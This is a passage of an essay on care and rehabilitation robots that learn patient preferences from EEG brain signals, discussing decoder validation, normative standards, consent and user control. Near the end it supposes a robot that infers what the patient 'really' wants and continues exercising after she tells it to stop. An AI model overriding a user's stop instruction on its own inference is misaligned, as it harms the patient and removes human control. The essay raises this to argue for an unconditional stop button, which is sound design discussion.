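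Asking the patient afterwards can show which model is right. In the evening, the robot could go through the day's 40 repetitions with her and ask which ones she had wanted to be easier. If she names 10, and the decoder had detected responses in 8 of those and in 21 of the other 30, the rates are 80 and 70 per cent, as in the effort model. The robot should then largely ignore her responses during this exercise. They may still be useful elsewhere, for instance when the robot hands her the wrong cup.

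Jeon and colleagues show how a robot can ask selectively, by choosing the kind of feedback that should reduce its uncertainty most while taking into account the burden on the user. In their simulated environments, demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later.

### Whether preferences are the right target

All these approaches try to find out what the patient prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions that aim. It disputes three assumptions behind much work on alignment: that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means satisfying preferences as fully as possible, and that AI systems should therefore follow the preferences of one or more people. It proposes that a system should instead follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in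 it should negotiate and agree on those standards.

A rehabilitation robot might be held to standards like those of a good physiotherapist, who explains the exercise, stays within safe limits, takes distress seriously and stops when asked. A negative brain response would then be a reason to check on the patient, and fewer such responses would not automatically count as success.

This approach also considers people who are not wearing the EEG cap, such as other patients who share the robot. But somebody has to represent them in the negotiation, and a clinic might argue for standards that suit its budget. Even with standards, it is still necessary to know about the individual, because how hard to push depends partly on what this patient hopes to do with her arm.

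The challenge applies to ratings and considered choices as much as to brain responses, so it is no reason to favor any of them as a measure of preference. But it weakens the argument that better access to the brain would by itself produce a better-aligned system.

### Consent and control over what the robot learns

Suppose a man feels uneasy whenever his care robot lets in a neighbour with a scarred face, and he is ashamed of feeling that way. If the robot learns from ratings, he can rate the visit well or not at all, but if it learns from his EEG, it may start to keep the neighbour waiting. His reaction is sincere, but he never got to decide whether the robot should learn from it.

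Agreeing to wear the cap does not solve this, because he can't foresee every reaction he will have. Donoso recognises that brain data need stronger consent procedures than other training data, and clear rules on privacy and ownership. Donoso also calls for strong measures to protect freedom of thought, because brain activity precedes voluntary actions and might predict them.

Yet some of the advantages Donoso sees in brain data make informed consent harder. Developers might repurpose recordings from consumer devices, such as those people wear to play games, and future discoveries could let researchers extract new signals from old recordings. Nobody can give properly informed consent to revealing something that no one yet knows how to read. Donoso acknowledges that this open-endedness calls for more safeguards. People who rate chatbot answers for a living may also find it hard to refuse a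 headset if their job depends on wearing one.

A robot that is confident about what its user really wants could also ignore her instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". If the rehabilitation robot inferred that the patient wanted to recover and was only giving in to discomfort, it could have reason to continue after she told it to stop. Her stop button should therefore halt the arm whatever the robot has inferred about her preferences.

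Designers could also give users back some control over the learning. A switch could let the patient pause learning while keeping the cap on, and the robot could ask for her approval before changing the exercise. These steps would require some of the effort that neural feedback is supposed to save. For someone who cannot speak, the robot could use Luo and colleagues' method of announcing a change and treating an error response as a refusal, repeating the question often enough to make up for decoding mistakes. The person would know beforehand that the robot was asking and how it would use her response.
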